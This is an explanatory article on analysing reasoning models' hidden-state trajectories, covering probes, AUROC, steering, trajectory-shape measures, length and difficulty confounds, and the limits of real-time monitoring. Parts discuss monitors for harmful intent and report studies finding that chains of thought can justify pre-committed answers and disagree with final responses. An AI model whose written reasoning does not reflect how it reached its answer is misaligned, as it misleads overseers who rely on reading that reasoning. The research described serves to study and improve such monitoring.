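# Hidden-State Analysis of Language-Model Reasoning, and Why It Is Hard to Use in Real Time

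## What is a hidden-state trajectory, and when is an analysis of it post-hoc?

Hidden-state analysis of reasoning studies the vectors that a language model computes while it works through a problem in writing. A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Many current ones are reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text before they answer. In this text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, they try ideas, check them and sometimes abandon them. For every piece of the text, the model computes a set of vectors called its hidden states. Researchers have found that the path these vectors take over a trace carries information about whether the answer will be right, but they found it mostly in traces that the model had already finished. Whether this information is useful while the model is still writing is a separate question, and it is confusing partly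 because researchers use the word "post-hoc" for several different things.

### From tokens to a grid of vectors

A model reads and writes tokens, chunks of text usually shorter than a word. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, sets out the generating loop in equations. The model first looks up a vector for each token of the prompt; in Meta's Llama 3 this is a list of 4,096 numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes a weighted sum of the vectors that the layer below produced for that token and the tokens before it, then transforms the result further. This weighting is called attention, and it depends on the vectors themselves. From the top layer's vector for the latest token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 100,000 tokens,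 and uses these probabilities to draw one at random. It appends that token to the text and repeats the loop.

The hidden state h(ℓ, t) is the vector layer ℓ outputs for token t. It depends only on tokens 1 to t, because causal masking blocks attention to later tokens. *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi et al., 2025) describes a trace's hidden states as a two-dimensional array, with layers along one axis, tokens along the other and a vector in each cell. A trace of 10,000 tokens in a model with 40 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers fills 400,000 cells with about 1.6 billion numbers, so methods usually begin by discarding most of this data, for example by keeping one layer or averaging over blocks of tokens.

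A hidden-state trajectory is the sequence of a model's hidden states at one or more fixed layers, read from token to token. Some authors instead use the word for a path through the layers. *Curved Inference* (2025), for example, follows a single token's vector from layer to layer. That path is complete once the model has processed the token, whereas a path across tokens is complete only when the trace ends.

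*Curved Inference* also describes how models store their computations for earlier tokens instead of redoing them, so the earlier vectors stay fixed as the text grows. The hidden state for token 300 is the same vector whether a researcher reads it as soon as the model computes it or a week later from a file. Any hindsight in an analysis therefore comes from what the analyst does with the vectors.

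### Probes, AUROC and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built a very simple one. Using two-way questions, they averaged the hidden states from cases in which the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and a new hidden state scores high if it points the same way. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that simple probes of a single token were close to chance at reading the model's final answer from arbitrary points in a long trace, so they used a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. In work on stopping reasoning early, "probing" instead means interrupting the model with a prompt for a trial answer, as Li, Qin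 and colleagues (2026) do in *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help*. This makes the model generate extra tokens, whereas a probe in the first sense only does arithmetic on hidden states the model has already computed.

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) gives its standard interpretation as the chance that a random positive case ranks before a random negative one, "without committing to a particular decision threshold". Suppose three traces that end in right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two that end in wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The right trace scores higher in five of the six right–wrong pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives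 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A rule that acts during generation must set a threshold, and a good ranking does not guarantee a good threshold. *ROC Graphs* (Fawcett, 2003) gives an example in which all six positives score higher than all four negatives, so the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 misclassifies two of the negatives, which score 0.68 and 0.51.

Steering means adding a vector to hidden states during generation to change what the model does. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of their probe direction, α·w, to one layer's hidden state at every token after the prompt. In one of their examples, a model that had answered a sports question correctly changed its answer and justified it by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Adding a large enough vector in any direction disrupts a model, so they also tested random vectors of the same size. These changed up to about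 half of the answers, and the probe direction changed more. A steering test of this kind can give evidence that the output depends on the information a probe finds in the hidden states, which accurate prediction alone does not establish.

### What counts as post-hoc

An online signal at token t is a quantity that a monitor can compute from the prompt, the hidden states h(ℓ, s) with s no greater than t, and its own earlier readings. *AERIC* (2026), which describes a monitor for harmful dialogue, has useful terms for this. It calls a decision "prefix-measurable" if it depends only on the prefix, the part of the text written so far, and "same-pass" if it also needs no further run of the model. The monitor computes a raw score g(t) at each token and smooths it:

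m(t) = 0.3 · g(t) + 0.7 · m(t−1)

It raises a flag when m(t) reaches a threshold. Everything on the right-hand side is available at token t. A trial answer, by comparison, is prefix-measurable because it depends on nothing after token t, but it is not same-pass because it requires extra computation.

Post-hoc analysis uses something that a monitor at token t would not have. Researchers apply the term "post-hoc" to three different practices, and a study can involve one without the others.

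An analysis is post-hoc if it uses the finished trace. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) read a probe at every token. The probe's input is a running maximum, the largest value so far in each dimension, so the reading at token t is online because it uses only tokens up to t. They then summarize the whole curve of readings by, among other things, its behavior in each third of the reasoning and the position of its peak. These summaries are post-hoc, because the end of the first third is unknown until the trace ends. Vilas and colleagues use Latent-Trajectory signals, which score the shape of the path. One of these signals compares each step with the final state, so they dropped it when they scored partial traces. Even a plot of accuracy against "percentage of the trace" relies on hindsight, because token 3,000 could be 20% or 90% of the way through,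 depending on the trace's final length.

An analysis is also post-hoc when it depends on knowing the outcome of the trace it examines. To see how attention changes as a model nears a solution, Li and colleagues started from 500 mathematics problems and kept the 274 that the model got right. In each, they located the moment when a trial answer first came out correct, and measured how widely the model was spreading its attention at 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the way to that moment. In over 70% of cases, the spread had fallen by more than a tenth by the time the correct answer appeared. This finding motivates their method, but a live monitor could not repeat the procedure, because locating that moment requires the right answer. The stopping rule they then built does not require it, because the rule compares the current spread with the spread at the first checkpoint. Training a probe on old traces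 with known outcomes is not post-hoc in this sense either, as long as the probe is then used on new traces.

The last practice, choosing layers or thresholds after seeing the results, is the easiest to overlook. Boppana and colleagues trained one probe per layer and report the best-performing layer, with the others in an appendix. Cox and colleagues also chose the layer with the highest AUROC on their test questions. Even if none of forty layers carried any information, the highest of their AUROCs on a small test set would still be somewhat above 0.5. This effect can hardly matter for the scores of 0.99 that Cox and colleagues reached on two of their four tasks, but it may account for part of the result on their logic puzzles, where three of the five models scored about 0.7. Making such choices on separate data avoids the problem. *AERIC* sets its threshold on held-out examples so that at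 most 10% of safe responses set off the alarm, and Vilas and colleagues tune theirs on one part of the data and test on the rest.

Offline testing is different from post-hoc analysis. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) tests a rule that stops the reasoning at the first intermediate answer in which a probe has enough confidence. The rule uses only what the model has produced so far, but the paper replays it over complete, stored traces. Replay closely approximates live use of a stopping rule, except that it leaves out the time the monitor takes. It cannot replace a live test of a rule that changes the reasoning, because the stored trace does not contain what the model would have written after the change.

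The term "post-hoc reasoning" describes the model's behavior, not the researcher's analysis. Cox and colleagues use it for cases in which the model's answer is fixed before the chain of thought begins, so that the written steps justify a "pre-committed" answer. They detect it from the hidden state at the last token before the trace starts, so post-hoc reasoning can be detected online, before any of the steps are written. If models often settle on answers early, a monitor can get more information early on.

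### The decisions at stake

An online signal is useful if it can change what happens next. While the model is generating a trace, a controller (the program that runs the model) has five main options.

- Continue. This is the default, and a controller that leaves the model alone has still made a choice.
- Stop. The controller ends the reasoning before its natural end and asks for the answer, which researchers call early exit. Boppana and colleagues do this when their probe's confidence is high enough.
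- Resample. The controller discards an attempt and draws a new one, or keeps one of several. Vilas and colleagues accept the first attempt whose score clears a threshold and fall back on a majority vote if none of five does. In another experiment they run five attempts side by side and drop four of them after 2,000 tokens.
- Switch approach. The model carries on from the same trace, but with a push towards a different method. When the model attends more to its previous step than to its current one, Li and colleagues insert a sentence telling it that its reasoning was wrong and that it should try another way.
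- Correct. The controller has the model find and repair a specific fault. In *NeuReasoner* (2026), small networks watch a sliding window of recent reasoning and, on a pattern typical of failure, force in a special token. The model has learned in earlier training to respond to that token by diagnosing its error and fixing it.

Li and colleagues combine several of these in one controller. At each "Wait", it prompts the model for a trial answer and checks the model's confidence in that answer and the spread of its attention. If attention has narrowed and confidence is high, the controller stops the reasoning. If attention has narrowed but confidence is low, it tilts the output slightly towards the trial answer. If attention has not narrowed, it either lets the model continue or applies the push to switch. These signals come from attention weights and output probabilities, not hidden states,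 but any hidden-state monitor would have to support the same actions.

### Why read hidden states when there is text

The trace is in plain language and is simpler to read than hidden states, but it may not reflect the computation that produces the answer. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared the reasoning of seven models with their final responses on two safety datasets and found that the two disagreed about harmfulness in 3 to 12% of cases, depending on model and dataset. Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer to easy questions from the hidden states well before the text revealed it. Vilas and colleagues point out that some experimental models produce intermediate vectors with no text to read.

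Wang (2026), in the position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, goes furthest and argues that researchers should study the hidden-state path by default, not the text. Wang treats results from probes alone as only suggestive, because they show what can be predicted and not what causes the answer. The text can also affect the answer. On one of the four tasks that Cox and colleagues studied, replacing a model's reasoning with a misleading version changed the answer more than half the time in every model they tried. There seems to be a good case for reading hidden states alongside the text, but a weaker one for reading them instead of it.

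The other reason is that monitoring hidden states adds little computation, since the model produces them anyway. The monitor in *AERIC*, which has 387 trainable parameters in its scoring heads, added 2.34% to average response time, while a separate guard model that reads the output as it appears added 79.40%. *The cognitive companion* (2026) reports no measurable overhead for a probe that watches for deteriorating reasoning. *SpecExit* (2025) points out that generating trial answers can use up the time saved by a shorter trace, and proposes hidden states as a signal that takes less computation.

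### The claim

One objection to analyses of hidden-state trajectories is that they lack real-time sensitivity. *TRACES* (2026) makes a version of this objection, faulting earlier frameworks for analyzing reasoning traces because their users apply them after generation rather than during it. A stronger version is that running the same analysis during generation would not help, because the informative part of the trajectory would arrive too late, the readings from a single unfinished trace would be too noisy to act on, or even a correct warning might be too loosely tied to any remedy for the controller to use it.

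These are separate objections, and a high AUROC on finished traces resolves none of them. *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (2026), which studies the timing of events within traces, states that a live signal must improve a decision enough to justify observing and analyzing the trace.

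## How is the shape of a reasoning trajectory measured?

The simplest measurements of a hidden-state trajectory are the distance between its start and end, its total length and how direct it is. They need only arithmetic on the vectors, not a trained classifier. Researchers still have to use problems with known answers to check whether a high value goes with right or wrong answers. Establishing what the value reflects is harder, because long traces and hard problems also change the trajectory's shape.

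### Distance, ground covered and direction

Vilas and colleagues first cut a trace into blocks of 500 tokens. At each layer, they average the hidden states within each block into one vector, which smooths out fluctuations between neighboring tokens. A trace of 10,000 tokens becomes 20 vectors per layer. They chose 500 because even the dataset with the shortest outputs averaged about 5,000 tokens per output, which gives about ten points on the path. Blocks of 300 tokens gave equivalent results.

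Call the block vectors at one layer s(1), s(2), …, s(N), and write ‖x‖ for the length of a vector x. The three Latent-Trajectory signals are:

- Net Change = ‖s(N) − s(1)‖ / N
- Cumulative Change = ‖s(2) − s(1)‖ + ‖s(3) − s(2)‖ + … + ‖s(N) − s(N−1)‖
- Aligned Change = the average, over all N − 1 moves, of the cosine between the move s(n) − s(n−1) and the overall displacement s(N) − s(1)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Vilas and colleagues compute each signal at every layer and average over the layers to get one score per trace.

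Suppose a toy trace has one layer and four blocks, with the vectors (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) and (−1,0). The last vector is at distance 1 from the first, so Net Change is 1/4 = 0.25. The path moves right by 1 twice and then left by 3, so Cumulative Change is 5. The overall displacement points left, so the first two moves each have a cosine of −1 with it and the last has a cosine of +1, which makes Aligned Change (−1 − 1 + 1)/3 = −0.33. The path is long but ends near its start, and most of its moves lead away from its endpoint.

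Vilas and colleagues tested the signals on three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-14B. Each model made five attempts at each problem in three datasets: 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 180 travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through 6 to 13 points. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect attempts was 0.71 for Net Change, 0.74 for Cumulative Change and 0.73 for Aligned Change.

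They compared these with two kinds of baseline. Cross-layer measures, which follow an earlier method called Chain-of-Embedding, record how much the vector changes from one layer to the next instead of from one block to the next. These measures averaged 0.58 for the size of the change and 0.67 for its angle. Output-confidence measures use the probabilities the model assigns when a prompt asks for its final answer. They did worse overall, with 0.59 for the gap between the top two candidates, 0.49 for perplexity and 0.44 for entropy. Even with its sign flipped, entropy would reach only 0.56.

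Results varied a good deal around these averages. Qwen3 on AIME reached 0.91 to 0.95 with the three signals, while the other eight combinations of model and benchmark all fell between about 0.63 and 0.79. The new signals' main advantage over the cross-layer ones is that a high value of a given signal favors the same outcome in every combination. On AIME, the cross-layer size measure scored 0.80 for the DeepSeek model and 0.30 for Qwen3, so a large value favored a right answer in one model and a wrong answer in the other. Such a measure can't predict correctness without labeled examples from the same model.

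### What the signs could mean

Cumulative Change correlated negatively with correctness (−0.38 on a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1), while Net Change (0.28) and Aligned Change (0.32) correlated positively. Correct answers tended to come from traces whose hidden states changed less in total, ended farther from their start relative to the trace's length, and moved more consistently towards their endpoint. Vilas and colleagues interpret this as the difference between productive reasoning and wandering.

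That is plausible, but the distance between hidden states does not measure progress towards a solution. The average vector of a block probably reflects, among other things, what kind of text the model is writing. Some evidence for this comes from *PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), a diagnostic tool for finished traces. It uses a language model to label each step as setup, computation, verification or final answer, and separately clusters the hidden states. In one model, on GPQA questions, verification steps occupied a different region of hidden-state space from the other three kinds. Across four models, failed traces moved from computation into verification more often than successful ones (by 4.1 percentage points) and returned to computation less often (by 5.9 points). In the longer failures, the model typically wrote down a candidate answer about 28% of the way through, then kept leaving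 it and coming back, with a median of eight separate visits. A path that repeatedly crosses between regions would have a high Cumulative Change and a low Aligned Change, so "wandering" may be a fair description, but the behavior is also visible in the text. Chang and colleagues state that PRISM is a tool for analysis and does not directly improve reasoning.

A straight path is not always better, since a model may reverse direction to correct a mistake. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies similar measures to models that reason in vectors instead of text. These include arc length, which is another name for Cumulative Change, and the cosine between each move and the next. In the toy trace, that cosine is +1 at the first turn and −1 at the reversal. The paper treats these measures as descriptions of geometry, not reasoning quality, because good reasoning may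 branch, revise or explore several approaches.

### Token by token and layer by layer

Averaging over 500 tokens and then over all layers could hide short events that happen at particular depths. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, keep the full grid instead. For every token t and layer ℓ they compute two distances:

- time change: T(ℓ, t) = ‖h(ℓ, t) − h(ℓ, t−1)‖, the distance from the previous token's vector at the same layer
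- layer change: D(ℓ, t) = ‖h(ℓ, t) − h(ℓ−1, t)‖, the distance from the same token's vector one layer below

They then stretched all traces to a common length, averaged the grids of correct and incorrect traces separately, and subtracted one average from the other. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, the time change and the layer change both tended to be larger in correct traces, mostly near the end. The difference in time change was spread over many of the upper layers, and the difference in layer change was concentrated at a few depths. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no special training in reasoning, the differences were small throughout.

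This pattern led them to a score that measures movement over time but counts it mainly at the layers where the vector is changing most. They call it StALT, for Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition. At each token, every layer receives a weight:

w(ℓ, t) = exp(D(ℓ, t)) / [sum of exp(D(k, t)) over all layers k]

StALT is the average over tokens of the weighted time change, that is, of the sum over layers of w(ℓ, t) · T(ℓ, t).

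In practice, the weighting gives nearly all the weight to one layer. If one layer changes the vector by 50 and another by 80, the exponentials differ by a factor of about ten trillion. When Furuya and Tanimura replaced the weights with a strict choice of the single most active layer, the AUROC for their five reasoning models on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) stayed the same to three decimal places. In effect, StALT finds the layer that changed the vector most at each token, measures how far that layer's output has moved since the previous token, and averages these distances.

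The most informative way to judge how well the measure predicts correctness is to compare it with the number of tokens the model generated, counting shorter as better. The table gives AUROCs on full outputs, averaged here over three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), and separately for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Dataset | Qwen3: StALT | Qwen3: token count | gpt-oss-20b: StALT | gpt-oss-20b: token count |
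|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| MATH-500 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

On the Qwen3 models, StALT is about as good as counting tokens, and slightly better on the science questions. On gpt-oss-20b it is worse on all five datasets and much worse on three. For Llama on MATH-500, token count scored 0.79 and StALT 0.56. Furuya and Tanimura describe StALT as competitive with length-based baselines, which is fair for Qwen3, the family in which they first saw the pattern, but harder to defend for reasoning models in general.

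These results appear to conflict with those of Vilas and colleagues, because correct traces moved more than incorrect ones according to StALT but less according to Cumulative Change. Both can be true because StALT is an average per token and Cumulative Change is a total. The 500-token blocks used for Cumulative Change also remove the token-to-token movement that StALT measures. A short trace with large steps would have a high StALT and a low Cumulative Change.

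Furuya and Tanimura interpret StALT as a marker of internal computation and tested this with interventions. On integer-answer mathematics problems, the score rose when they switched on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, which makes the model write out long reasoning. On GPQA, the score was highest with thinking mode off, even though accuracy was higher with it on. They suggest that long stretches of recalling facts dilute the average. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the mathematics problems, its accuracy on those problems rose slightly and its StALT fell steadily. So although higher scores tend to go with right answers within one model, we cannot tell which of two models, or two settings of the same model, reasons better by comparing their scores.

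### Movement through the layers

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, asked whether the way a vector changes from layer to layer, rather than from token to token, distinguishes a correct answer from an incorrect one. They gave the model a question with one candidate answer, rather than letting it reason freely, and collected the vectors at every token and layer. They then did the same for the other candidates.

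They began with formulas borrowed from the physics of motion. Velocity is the size of the change at a layer, acceleration is the difference between one velocity and the next, and curvature measures how sharply the direction turns. Velocity worked best. On some datasets it picked the right answer more often than the model did, but on others it did not, and the results were even less consistent with a second model. No formula was reliable across tasks, and they concluded that hand-written rules of this kind are insufficient.

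Damirchi and colleagues trained an LSTM, a small recurrent network that processes a sequence step by step while keeping a running memory. Its input is the layer-to-layer changes in the hidden states, token by token. They hoped these changes would reflect what the model does to its representation, while the raw vectors would mostly reflect which words it is processing. They trained the network on one question-answering dataset and tested it on eight others. With the Llama model, it beat a linear probe of the middle layer on average for each of the eight training sets they tried, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. When trained on the ARC-Challenge science questions, for example, it averaged 79% on the other datasets, compared with 70% for the probe.

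Their ablations leave some doubt about why it works. An LSTM that read the raw vectors instead of the changes did better when trained on ARC-Challenge (84%), equally well when trained on an easier version of that set, and clearly worse when trained on a third dataset (70% against 77%). A network that received the same changes without information about their order transferred less well in all three cases. So the order of the updates seems to matter, and using changes instead of vectors may matter less than the paper suggests. Damirchi and colleagues suggest studying the model's own multi-step reasoning next.

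### Rival explanation: length

Longer paths tend to be less direct simply because they are longer. Directness is the distance between a path's start and end, divided by the path's total length. If a path consists of random steps of equal size, its length grows in proportion to the number of steps, but its distance from the start typically grows only with the square root of that number. Directness therefore falls from about 0.1 after 100 steps to about 0.05 after 400, even though the steps are still random and the same size. Ecologists who study animal tracks have long known this. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) shows how much this effect matters for language models.

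One study compared six reasoning models with their instruction-tuned counterparts on 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (puzzles about whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). It measured the directness of the trajectory from token to token at a fixed layer, and how that directness correlates with problem difficulty. To remove the effect of length, the researchers fitted a line for each model and layer predicting directness from the logarithm of the number of tokens, and kept only the part of directness that the line did not predict.

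For the reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 before correcting for length and +0.41 after. Harder problems seem to produce more meandering paths in the raw data, but after the correction their paths are more direct than expected for their length. The sign also reversed in the other two domains, though the corrected correlations were smaller, at +0.05 in mathematics and +0.26 in satisfiability. Reasoning models differed clearly from their counterparts only in programming, where the counterparts' median was −0.04. The size of the effect depends somewhat on the form of the correction, so +0.41 is a rough estimate. Gjølbye and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and length-corrected statistics.

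This matters for the Latent-Trajectory signals because Aligned Change is closely related to directness. The moves of a path add up to its overall displacement, so if all moves have the same length, Aligned Change equals directness exactly. (In the toy trace, where the moves are unequal, directness is 1/5 = 0.2 and Aligned Change is −0.33.) Cumulative Change is a sum with one term per move, so it grows with trace length. Only Net Change corrects for trace length, by dividing by N, and this works only if displacement grows in proportion to trace length. If a short and a long trace end equally far from where they started, the long one gets a lower Net Change just because it is longer.

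Vilas and colleagues tested length in one experiment by answering each problem with the shortest of the five attempts. This lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average compared with a majority vote, and they conclude that length alone is an unreliable guide. The average includes swings of 10 points in both directions on AIME, where 10 points is three problems. The experiment also compares attempts at the same problem, whereas their AUROCs are computed over attempts at all of a dataset's problems together. They do not report an AUROC for length alone, so it is unclear how much of the 0.74 a token count would have achieved, though the results for StALT suggest it could be most of it.

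Furuya and Tanimura sorted Qwen3-4B's traces on MATH-500 into groups of similar length and found that StALT still predicted correctness within the groups. This is evidence that StALT is not only a proxy for length, but the test covers one model and one dataset.

### Rival explanation: difficulty

A measure could also predict correctness by detecting that a problem is hard. Models fail more often on hard problems, so any property of the path that tracks difficulty will separate right answers from wrong ones, even if it doesn't indicate whether a given attempt is going well.

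The effective dimension of a path is the number of independent directions needed to account for a given share, say 95%, of its variation. The toy trace lies on a line, so its effective dimension is 1. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, found that effective dimension closely tracks difficulty. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, paths had an average effective dimension of 155 on 43 easy mathematics questions and 285 on 43 hard ones. Effective dimension separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.96, and of 0.90 and 0.94 in two smaller models. Length may contribute here too, since a path of n points can vary in at most n − 1 directions, which limits the effective dimension of a short solution to an easy question. Gjølbye and colleagues found that a nearly identical measure depended on length in their data and was less strongly related to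 difficulty after correction for length.

Masoomi and colleagues also predict correctness, using a trained classifier whose inputs include the path's average position, endpoints and speed. On full responses, it reached AUROCs of 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90 for the three models, from smallest to largest. In a matched comparison on the largest model, it scored 0.91, against 0.76 for the better of two versions of Chain-of-Embedding, though Chain-of-Embedding is not trained on correct and incorrect examples.

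We can calculate from their accuracy figures how well difficulty alone predicts correctness. The largest model solved 96% of the easy questions and 48% of the hard ones, so a score based only on a question's difficulty group would have an AUROC of 0.80 for correctness. The same calculation gives 0.78 for the smallest model and 0.84 for the middle one. The trained classifier improves on these AUROCs by about 0.10 for the largest and smallest models and by 0.01 for the middle one. Mixing very easy and very hard questions makes this an extreme case, but the AUROCs of Vilas and colleagues and of Furuya and Tanimura also pool problems of different difficulty.

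Damirchi and colleagues control for difficulty by comparing right and wrong candidate answers to the same question. For reasoning traces, the equivalent is to compare several attempts at one problem, some right and some wrong. A controller could reasonably use a score that only detects difficulty to decide whether to spend more tokens on a question, but not to choose which of five attempts to keep.

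## What can a trained probe read from hidden states, and is the reading real?

Formulas for distance and direction treat all dimensions of a hidden state alike. A probe instead learns from labeled examples which combination of the vector's thousands of numbers best predicts an outcome. This usually makes probes more accurate, but it also makes it harder to tell what they detect. A probe trained on right and wrong answers will use anything that differs between the two groups, which could be the length of the trace or the difficulty of the question rather than the quality of the reasoning.

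### Grading intermediate answers

Much of this work builds on *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. A long trace usually contains several answers, because the model proposes one, checks it and sometimes changes it. The researchers asked whether the hidden state at each of these answers shows that the answer is right. They built their training data in four steps:

1. They split each trace at paragraph breaks and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively".
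2. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, find the answer in each chunk, if there was one, and compare it with the reference answer.
3. They merged each chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk with one, so that every chunk had a label, right or wrong.
4. They kept the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk.

Suppose the correct answer is 14. A trace first reaches 12, changes it to 14 after "wait", and confirms 14 after "alternatively". This trace gives three training examples, labeled wrong, right and right.

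The probe is a small neural network that turns the hidden state e into a probability p that the answer is right. The researchers tried several network sizes. For many combinations of model and dataset they ended up with the simplest one, a weighted sum:

p = σ(w · e + b)

Here w and b are learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The information seems easy to extract.

The probes did well on mathematics. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME. On logic puzzles it was 0.67, slightly below the 0.7 that the paper gives as a minimum for all its probes. Plain accuracy is harder to interpret because most intermediate answers are right. The MATH probe classified 80% of answers correctly, but always predicting "right" would do nearly as well, since about 77% of the model's intermediate answers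 in the training data were right. The GSM8K probe for another model, QwQ-32B, was 83% accurate but labeled almost every answer as right.

The probes were also fairly well calibrated, meaning their probabilities matched how often the answers were right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions with similar probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The ECE was 0.03 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, and between 0.01 and 0.14 across all six models and four datasets. Calibration is useful in a live system because a controller can treat a reading of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the answer is right. But a probe that gave every MATH answer a probability of 0.77 would also be almost perfectly calibrated, even though it could not distinguish right answers from wrong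 ones.

### Reading the end of each step

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, predicted whether a model's final answer would be right. They gave Llama 3.1 8B problems from GSM8K and had it mark the start of each step ("Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on) and of its final answer. They then took the hidden state at the token just before each marker, when the model had finished one step and not yet begun the next.

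The hidden states fall into separate regions according to step number. Linear probes recognized the states before Step 1 more than 99% of the time at every layer, while later steps became separable only in deeper layers. When the model's output format was unconstrained, the same probes reached 83 to 93% at their best layers, compared with 59% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the hidden state seems to encode how far the solution has progressed, though not necessarily how good it is.

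To predict correctness, Sun and colleagues took the state just before the answer marker and the change in state over the last step, compressed them to 128 numbers, and fitted a linear probe. Its AUROC was 0.87 at the best layer, compared with about 0.63 on average for features from the first steps. They also ran controls, averaging the best layer's AUROC over three training runs:

| Predictor | AUROC |
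|---|---|
| Hidden-state features from the last step | 0.852 |
| Output-level features, such as how certain the model is of its next token | 0.765 |
| Number of steps only | 0.649 |

On traces resampled to balance the lengths of right and wrong solutions, the hidden-state features still scored 0.847. Picking the best layer afterwards probably inflates these figures a little, and the main result varied by about 0.04 between training runs, but the probe clearly picks up more than the number of steps.

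In the abstract of the version published at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, Sun and colleagues call this "mid-reasoning prediction". That seems generous, because the best features exist only when the model is about to write the answer marker. The last step may already contain the answer by then, so the probe's output may reflect an answer already written rather than predict one. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied another model, Ouro-RLTT, which passes each token through its layers four times. In 56% of its usable answers to a set of logic puzzles, the model stated the correct conclusion before the final-answer line.

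### A reading at every token

The token-by-token probe of Chrabąszcz and colleagues predicts either whether the final response will be harmful or whether a mathematical answer will be wrong. At each model layer it uses, a small network turns each token's hidden state into a shorter vector, and the probe keeps the highest value each dimension has reached so far. Values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 at three successive tokens become 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, so a brief signal still counts at later tokens. The probe then turns each layer's maximums into a score, and another small network combines the scores from about a dozen layers into one probability for each token.

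For mathematics, Chrabąszcz and colleagues train the probe on solutions from ProcessBench, a public dataset with annotated errors, rather than on the model's own reasoning. They put each solution into a template that ends by asking whether the reasoning contains an error, and use the hidden states that the model computes while processing this text. This avoids generating and labeling long traces, but the probe then has to work on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on.

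A second classifier then uses summaries of the resulting curve, such as its slope, any jump where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins, and how often it crosses its average. The most useful summaries for harmfulness described where the curve settles, while those for mathematics described how much it fluctuates.

In an earlier version of the paper, the running maximum seemed essential. With Qwen3-8B and template data, the AUROC for harmfulness was 0.95 with the maximum, 0.51 with only the last token and 0.34 with the average over tokens. The proposed explanation was that harmful intent shows up at only a few tokens, so a maximum captures it, while an average dilutes it among thousands of neutral tokens.

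The revised version withdraws most of this. Averaging now reaches 0.913, almost the same as the maximum at 0.925, and only the last token is clearly worse, at 0.720. The old averaging result of 0.34 was already suspicious. A fully diluted signal gives an AUROC of 0.5, whereas 0.34 means that the probe ranked cases backwards, which suggests a mismatch between training and test data. It is more believable that a single token does worse, since Boppana and colleagues also found that simple single-token probes did poorly at arbitrary points in a trace.

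Mathematical errors were harder to predict than harmful responses. Without the curve summaries, the probes had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76 on MATH and between 0.31 and 0.76 on GSM8K. Adding the summaries raised the AUROC on MATH by 0.063 on average for problem types the second classifier had not seen. On GSM8K, two of Google's Gemma models gained far more, 0.243 and 0.566, but their original probes had scored lowest. Reversing a probe's sign alone would raise an AUROC of 0.31 to 0.69, so part of these gains may come from the second classifier correcting the sign.

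### Moving a probe to another task

A probe that detects sound reasoning in general should still work when the task changes. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* transferred well between similar mathematics datasets. The MATH probe scored 0.83 on GSM8K, and the GSM8K probe scored 0.80 on MATH. On logic puzzles, they scored only 0.63 and 0.56, respectively.

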